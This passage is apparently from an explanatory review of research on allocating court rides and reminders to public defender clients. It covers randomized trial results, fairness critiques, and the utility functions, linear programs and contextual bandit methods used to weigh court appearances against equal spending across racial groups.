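The most popular option in the first survey might be illegal. To divide rides evenly by race, an agency would have to rank Black and white clients separately and accept a smaller gain per dollar from the Black clients. American courts generally require a government that treats people differently by race to show a compelling reason and a method narrowly tailored to it. The 2023 article calls this heightened scrutiny "notoriously difficult to satisfy". Later in the month the journal accepted the article, the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which made racial preferences in other public programs look harder to defend.

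Chohlas-Wood and colleagues concede that policymakers may have to use geography or income instead of race. An agency could rank clients by how much a ride would help them and ignore what it costs. In the earlier example, the client five miles away would come first. The agency would buy fewer rides in total and would favor distant clients of every race. But both surveys asked how to divide help between Black and white clients. An agency that plans to divide it between distant and nearby clients would have to ask about that instead, and people might answer differently.

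### Whether a ride gets people to court

Respondents could choose sensibly only if the numbers they were shown were roughly right. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues assumed for simplicity that everyone who gets a ride appears in court, and both these numbers and the Santa Clara estimates depend on that assumption.

The best available evidence on transport comes from Seattle. In *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?*, Brough, Freedman and colleagues (2022) report what they describe as the first randomized trial of transport subsidies for defendants. On randomly chosen days, public defender clients leaving jail received a free public transit card. The first cards held $15, and half the recipients had used up the money within 22 days, although their hearings came 27 days later on average. From late November 2019, the cards instead gave two to three months of free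 travel. The researchers planned to include 4,000 defendants, but the Covid-19 pandemic ended the trial in March 2020 with only 468.

Defendants missed their first pretrial hearing 42 percent of the time without a card and 47 percent with one. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the 95 percent confidence interval still included reductions of up to 6 percentage points. Defendants offered months of free travel and their comparison group both missed the hearing 49 percent of the time, and the interval included reductions of up to 15 points. Cardholders were significantly more likely to receive a warrant for missing any hearing, at 51 percent against 40 percent. That difference may well be due to chance, since the trial was small and tested several outcomes.

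Even the most favorable of these figures is far below the simulations' assumption that a ride prevents every missed hearing. A drop from 49 to 34 percent would prevent about three in ten. However, a transit card helps less than a car to the door, and more than a third of the people who received the longer pass did not use it within 60 days. A trial with cars would be a closer test. J-PAL's *Lowered Failure to Appear in Criminal Cases Through Free Rideshare Transportation* outlines one for a courthouse in Massachusetts, with about 400 defendants offered free rides and 400 for comparison.

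If rides are less effective than assumed by the same proportion for everyone, the relative differences between the options stay the same. At 30% of the assumed effect, option B would produce 219 extra appearances and option C 213. But rides may mainly help people who live far from court, while people who live nearby miss hearings for other reasons. In that case, the efficient policy would send more rides to Black residents than it does in the simulation, and the conflict between efficiency and equality would shrink or disappear.

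Some people miss court because they forget. In Santa Clara, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues randomly assigned 5,709 public defender clients to receive text message reminders seven days, three days and one day before each court date, or none. At the first court date, judges issued warrants for 12.1 percent of clients without reminders and 9.7 percent of those with them. Of clients without reminders, 6.6 percent went to jail for missing court, compared with 5.2 percent of those with reminders, a difference of 1.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 2.6).

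The messages cost about 60 cents per client per case, or roughly $25 for each warrant avoided at the first court date, excluding setup costs. Brough and colleagues calculated that months of free travel would cost at least $500 for each missed hearing avoided, even using the most favorable end of their estimates. An office can afford to remind every client whose phone number it has, so it does not need to choose between racial groups. Reminders do not help people who have no reliable phone, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that reminders may not help people who remember the date but cannot get to court.

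### Changing what happens to people who miss court

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks research on fair algorithms considers too few alternatives. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) distinguishes formal algorithmic fairness, which examines a decision in isolation, from substantive algorithmic fairness, which also examines why groups differ beforehand and what happens to people afterwards. His main example is pretrial detention. He argues that past and present discrimination has left Black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes, so even a perfectly accurate risk score would lead judges to jail a larger share of Black defendants. Measuring the trade-offs between different kinds of fairness does not solve this, because researchers who do so still assume that a judge can only release or detain. Green counts the 2017 paper by Corbett-Davies, Goel and their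 co-authors among the work that takes structural reform "off the table".

He recommends reducing the disparities that exist before a decision and the harm an unfavorable decision causes. In the ride program, the first might mean holding hearings closer to where Black or Vietnamese residents live, and the second might mean no longer jailing people for missing a court date.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues raise the second possibility themselves. At the end of *Learning to be Fair*, they write that discouraging judges from issuing bench warrants may be a simpler and more effective way to reduce jail time than paying for rides. If attendance fell as a result, reminders, social services or rides could help offset the drop. In their article on reminders, they suggest that judges could reserve warrants for the most egregious cases, and that courts could let people handle less serious cases online.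 They also accept that equal spending might not be worth considering if an agency had enough money to help everyone.

The surveys offered none of these possibilities. Respondents could only decide how to divide a fixed budget between two groups, not whether missing court should lead to jail. Green's argument therefore applies to the surveys as well as to fairness constraints. But a public defender cannot order judges to stop issuing warrants, and an office with $50,000 for rides still has to decide which clients get them.

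## Computing and learning a policy from stated preferences

After an office has decided how to weigh court appearances against an even spread of spending, it still has to turn that preference into a decision about each client. In *Learning to be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do this with a utility function that scores every policy the budget allows. If nobody knows how much rides to court help, a computer estimates the effect while the ride program runs.

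### The utility function

For an office that cares about appearances and equal spending, the formula is:

*U* = (share of clients who appear) − *λ* × (sum of the groups' spending gaps)

A group's spending gap is the difference between its average spending per person and the average for all clients, and a shortfall counts the same as an excess. The weight *λ*, which is zero or more, determines how many appearances an office would give up to narrow these gaps. If *λ* is 0.001, an office with 1,000 clients would give up one appearance to bring one group's average spending $1 closer to the overall average.

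The general version lets an office replace the share of clients who appear with any reward that depends on the client, the action and the result. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest a reward that counts rides as well as appearances, and gives both more weight for people who often encounter the police, because an open warrant is more likely to put them in jail. The penalty can also apply to gaps in rides or appearances, with a different weight for each group.

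A small example shows how *λ* works. Suppose 100 clients live near the court and 100 live far away. A ride costs $10 for a near client and $20 for a far client, and raises either client's chance of appearing by 0.25. The office has $1,000, or $5 per client.

| Where the money goes | Near rides | Far rides | Extra appearances | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the near group | 100 | 0 | 25 | 0.125 − 10*λ* |
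| Half to each group | 50 | 25 | 18.75 | 0.09375 |
| All to the far group | 0 | 50 | 12.5 | 0.0625 − 10*λ* |

If all the money goes to one group, that group is $5 above the average and the other is $5 below it, so the gaps add up to $10 and the penalty is 10*λ*. Equal spending removes this penalty but loses 6.25 appearances, or 0.03125 per client, so it is the best policy when *λ* is above 0.003125. Below that value, the best policy is to spend all the money on the near group.

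No value of *λ* makes it best to spend more than half the money on the far group, because that reduces appearances and creates a new gap. Yet some people want such a policy. In the first survey on dividing rides, the average answer and the share who chose the efficient policy together imply that at least a fifth of respondents wanted Black residents to get more rides than white residents.

An office that agreed with them would have to change the reward, for instance by counting a far client's appearance more than a near client's. Without a penalty, the far group would get all the money if its appearances counted more than twice as much. With *λ* at 0.003125, they would have to count more than three times as much, because the penalty now discourages spending more on the group the office wants to favor. Even an equal number of rides, the most popular answer in that survey, means spending more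 on the group with the longer rides. To equalize rides, the office could penalize gaps in rides instead of gaps in spending.

### Finding the best policy

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues find the best policy with a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum of unknown quantities, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those quantities. Computers can solve linear programs quickly even with thousands of unknowns. Here the main unknowns are the probabilities that each type of client receives each action. A type is a combination of features such as age, past appearances and distance from court.

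The spending gaps do not fit this form directly, because a gap counts as positive whether a group is above or below the average. The researchers use a standard method that adds an unknown *w*, called a slack variable, for each gap and requires the gap to lie between −*w* and *w*. A larger *w* lowers the score, so the computer makes *w* as small as possible, which is the size of the gap.

In the example, let *p* be a near client's chance of a ride and *q* a far client's. Average spending is 10*p* in the near group, 20*q* in the far group and 5*p* + 10*q* overall. The near group's gap is then 5*p* − 10*q*. The far group's gap has the same size and the opposite sign, so one *w* is enough for both. The computer has to maximize

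0.125*p* + 0.125*q* − 2*λw*

subject to these limits:

- 5*p* + 10*q* ≤ 5, which keeps average spending within $5 per client
- −*w* ≤ 5*p* − 10*q* ≤ *w*
- *p* and *q* lie between 0 and 1

When *λ* is below 0.003125, the solution is *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. When *λ* is above that value, the solution is *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.25, and a lottery decides which clients in each group get a ride.

With only two actions, an office could do without a linear program by ranking the clients in each group by benefit per dollar and trying different ways of dividing the budget. Simple rankings can fail when there are more actions. Suppose an office has $200, rides cost $20 and transit vouchers cost $4. For ten clients without cars, a ride adds 0.6 to the chance of appearing and a voucher adds 0.2. For forty clients with cars, a ride adds 0.1 and a voucher adds 0.03. Vouchers do more per dollar for both groups,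 but giving all fifty clients a voucher produces only 3.2 extra appearances, while giving rides to the ten clients without cars produces 6.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues solved randomly generated problems with 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five actions in one or two seconds, using free software on ordinary computers. They gave up some flexibility to get this speed. In their formula, a gap of $4 is twice as bad as a gap of $2. An office that thought it four times as bad would need to penalize the square of the gap, which a linear program does not allow.

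### How much data an office needs

So far the effects of rides have been known, but an office starting a new program would have to estimate them, perhaps by assigning rides at random for a while. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show that their guarantee requires the same number of clients whether or not the office also cares about equal spending. They assume that the office knows what rides cost and what mix of clients it serves, so it can calculate any policy's spending gaps exactly and has to estimate only the appearances. The utility lost by relying on estimates is at most twice the average, over all clients, of the largest error in the estimated reward of any action, and *λ* does not affect this limit.

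If the office estimates each type of client separately, the guarantee holds once the number of clients *n* satisfies

*n* ≥ (16*σ*²*XA* ÷ *u*²) × ln(4*XA* ÷ *δ*) × ln(2*X* ÷ *δ*)

where *X* is the number of client types, *A* the number of actions, *σ*² a measure of how much results vary, *u* the loss of utility the office will accept and *δ* the accepted chance of a larger loss. With ten types, three actions, a loss of 0.05 and a 5 percent chance of exceeding it, the formula requires about 2.2 million clients, more than 30 times the number of court dates in the Santa Clara records.

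Chohlas-Wood and colleagues did not aim for a tight limit, and the formula is more useful for seeing what drives the need for data. The number is so large partly because the calculation does not use data about one type of client to predict results for another. If the reward is a weighted sum of *d* features, the amount of data needed grows with *d*² instead of the number of types. A logistic model is the usual choice when the result is yes or no, and it is the case closest to a ride program, but the researchers have only preliminary results for it that rest on strong assumptions.

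The result on fairness would not apply to an office that wanted equal appearance rates. The office would have to estimate the gaps between groups as well as the total, and the estimate for a small group would depend on few people. The same problem would arise if the office could not predict the cost of its rides.

An experiment that assigns every action equally often can also waste money. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues imagine a population in which either of two actions costs $1 for 98 percent of people, while for the other 2 percent one action is free and the other costs $500. Assigning each action to half of each group in a sample of 1,000 people would cost about $5,980, including $5,000 for ten people. If each outcome is either a success or a failure, giving the 2 percent the free action without testing could lower the overall success rate by at most 2 percentage points. The researchers leave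 the design of cheaper experiments to future work.

### Learning while the program runs

Random assignment gives some rides to people who would have come anyway, and it continues to do so after the results have made this clear. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues instead use a contextual bandit, a learning method that chooses an action for each person from their features and improves as results come in. After assigning the first few clients at random, the computer repeats four steps for each new client:

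1. It estimates the effect of each action from the results for earlier clients.
2. It solves the linear program with those estimates.
3. It gives the client the action that the resulting policy selects.
4. It records whether the client appears in court.

A computer that always acts on its current estimates may never collect the data that would show it has underrated an option. Suppose rides and vouchers cost the same. After many rides, there is fairly strong evidence that a ride adds about 20 percentage points. After a few vouchers, the estimate for a voucher is 15 points, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 30.

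The researchers tried three ways of handling this. Under *ε*-greedy, the computer chooses the option with the highest estimate, here the ride, for all but a small share *ε* of clients, who get a random action. Under Thompson sampling, it draws a plausible value for each effect at random and chooses the voucher whenever the voucher's draw is higher. Under the upper confidence bound method, it uses an optimistic value for each effect, such as the 97.5th percentile of its estimate, and chooses the voucher until the voucher's optimistic value falls below the ride's.

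To compare them, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a program for 1,000 white and Vietnamese clients of the Santa Clara public defender. Each client could get a ride, a transit voucher or nothing, and the budget was $5,000. They ran the simulation 2,000 times and measured regret, the difference between a method's utility and that of a policy based from the start on every client's true chances.

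Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound method had much lower regret than random assignment and found better policies from the same number of clients. *ε*-greedy also reduced regret but took longer to find a good policy. Random assignment eventually led to a nearly ideal policy, but with high regret for the clients in the experiment. Ending it early and switching to the best policy found so far reduced regret but left the office with a worse policy.

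The penalty also reduced the spending gap that had prompted it:

| Learning method | Shortfall in spending per Vietnamese client, with the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | $2.21 | $3.36 |
| Thompson sampling | $1.21 | $2.19 |
| *ε*-greedy | $1.29 | $2.38 |

The shortfalls are relative to the $5 average for all clients. With the upper confidence bound method, Vietnamese clients still got 44 percent less than the average after the penalty. Thompson sampling left almost the same gap without the penalty, so the choice of learning method mattered about as much as the stated preference for equality. An office could therefore shift about a dollar per Vietnamese client through its choice of learning method, which looks like a technical decision.

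It is also unclear how strong a preference produced these figures. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues set *λ* at 0.0006 when describing the simulation, but give it as 0.004 when reporting the spending gaps and call this a mild preference. The smaller value means giving up 0.6 appearances per 1,000 clients to bring a group $1 closer to the average, and the larger means giving up four.

The office had no ride program to learn from, so the researchers had to make assumptions about how well rides and vouchers work. Real effects may be much smaller. If they were about as large as the effect of text message reminders, which took a trial with more than 5,000 people to measure, it would be hard to learn from a program with 1,000 clients which kinds of people benefit.

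Ordinary random assignment also did better in some respects than the comparison of regret suggests. The researchers tested many random designs, including one that gave rides to only 2 percent of clients and vouchers to another 2 percent. The cheaper designs produced less utility during the experiment but led to policies of about the same quality. None of them matched the upper confidence bound method's utility during the experiment for less money. But an office that cared mainly about its future policy could run a cheap randomized trial, which would also make it easier to test statistically whether rides work.

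In the simulation, the algorithm received each client's attendance result before choosing an action for the next client. A real office might offer a ride weeks before the hearing and deal with hundreds of other clients in the meantime. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that Thompson sampling has performed better with such delays in earlier research. They also suggest spending less on rides until results arrive, or using an early sign of success, such as a client's confirmation that they will attend. But confirmations can mislead if offering a ride increases them more than it increases attendance.

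### Penalty or constraint

In *Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness*, Chzhen, Giraud and colleagues (2023) proposed a different solution to the ride problem from the 2021 preprint of *Learning to be Fair*. They made fairness a constraint, like the budget, because they did not find it natural to treat it as a penalty. The office chooses a small tolerance, and each group's average spending must stay within that tolerance of the overall average. The algorithm then maximizes the number of appearances within these limits.

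They also objected that the preprint offered no strategy for minimizing regret. The preprint included simulations of a learning method, so the objection is fair only if they meant a method with a proven limit on regret. The published article still supports its learning loop only with simulations, because its proofs about data concern experiments planned in advance.

A very small tolerance is hard to guarantee. Even if an office hands out rides by lottery, chance leaves a gap between groups that is typically proportional to 1/√*T* for *T* clients. With 10,000 clients, the gap is about 0.01, ignoring constant factors, on a scale where the most expensive action costs 1. Earlier methods for clients with continuous features, such as distance from court, needed a tolerance of at least about 0.1.

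The algorithm of Chzhen and colleagues can handle tolerances close to 0.01. It sets a penalty for exceeding each limit, raising the penalty when the program runs above the limit and lowering it when the program is below. For each client, it picks the action with the best optimistic estimate after subtracting the penalties. Chzhen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the program stays within all its limits and total regret grows roughly in proportion to √*T*, so the average loss per client shrinks as the program continues.

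Chzhen and colleagues tested the algorithm on 10,000 artificial clients. The best possible policy brought 47.3 percent of clients to court with a tolerance of 0.025, and 46.9 percent with almost no tolerance. The algorithm, which had to learn how well rides and vouchers worked, achieved 46.3 and 45.8 percent. Learning and a safety margin on the budget together therefore lowered attendance by about one percentage point, more than twice the 0.4-point reduction from requiring near-perfect equality. Chzhen and colleagues could not repeat the Santa Clara simulation because the client records are confidential. They added that the preprint's public code seemed inconsistent with its description of the simulation.

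The two approaches often lead to the same policy. In the example with near and far clients, any *λ* above 0.003125 results in equal spending, and so does a tolerance of zero. But the approaches can lead to different policies when the facts change. If the office learns that a ride adds 0.5 to the chance of appearing instead of 0.25, equal spending loses 12.5 appearances instead of 6.25, and the *λ* above which it is the best policy doubles to 0.00625. An office with a *λ* of 0.004 would then switch to spending everything on the near group, while an office with a tolerance of zero would keep spending equally.

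Chohlas-Wood and colleagues prefer a penalty because they think the value of a policy depends on how much of one goal an office must sacrifice for another, and a fixed tolerance does not respond to that. If *λ* accurately describes what the office wants, the argument is convincing. But a limit in dollars is easier to understand and check than a weight of 0.004, and an office that must satisfy a court or a city council may prefer a guarantee.

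The right value of *λ* is also hard to determine. Someone who chooses equal spending in the example must have a *λ* of at least 0.003125, but it could be 0.004 or 4, and people with those two values would disagree if rides were twice as effective. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest showing stakeholders the predicted results of several policies and adjusting the formula until it reproduces their choices. For that to work, the questions would have to vary how many appearances must be given up for equality, which the researchers' own surveys did not do. The learning loop needs a value of *λ* at the start, before anyone knows how well rides work. An office can set a tolerance without that knowledge, but then it doesn't know how many appearances it is giving up.
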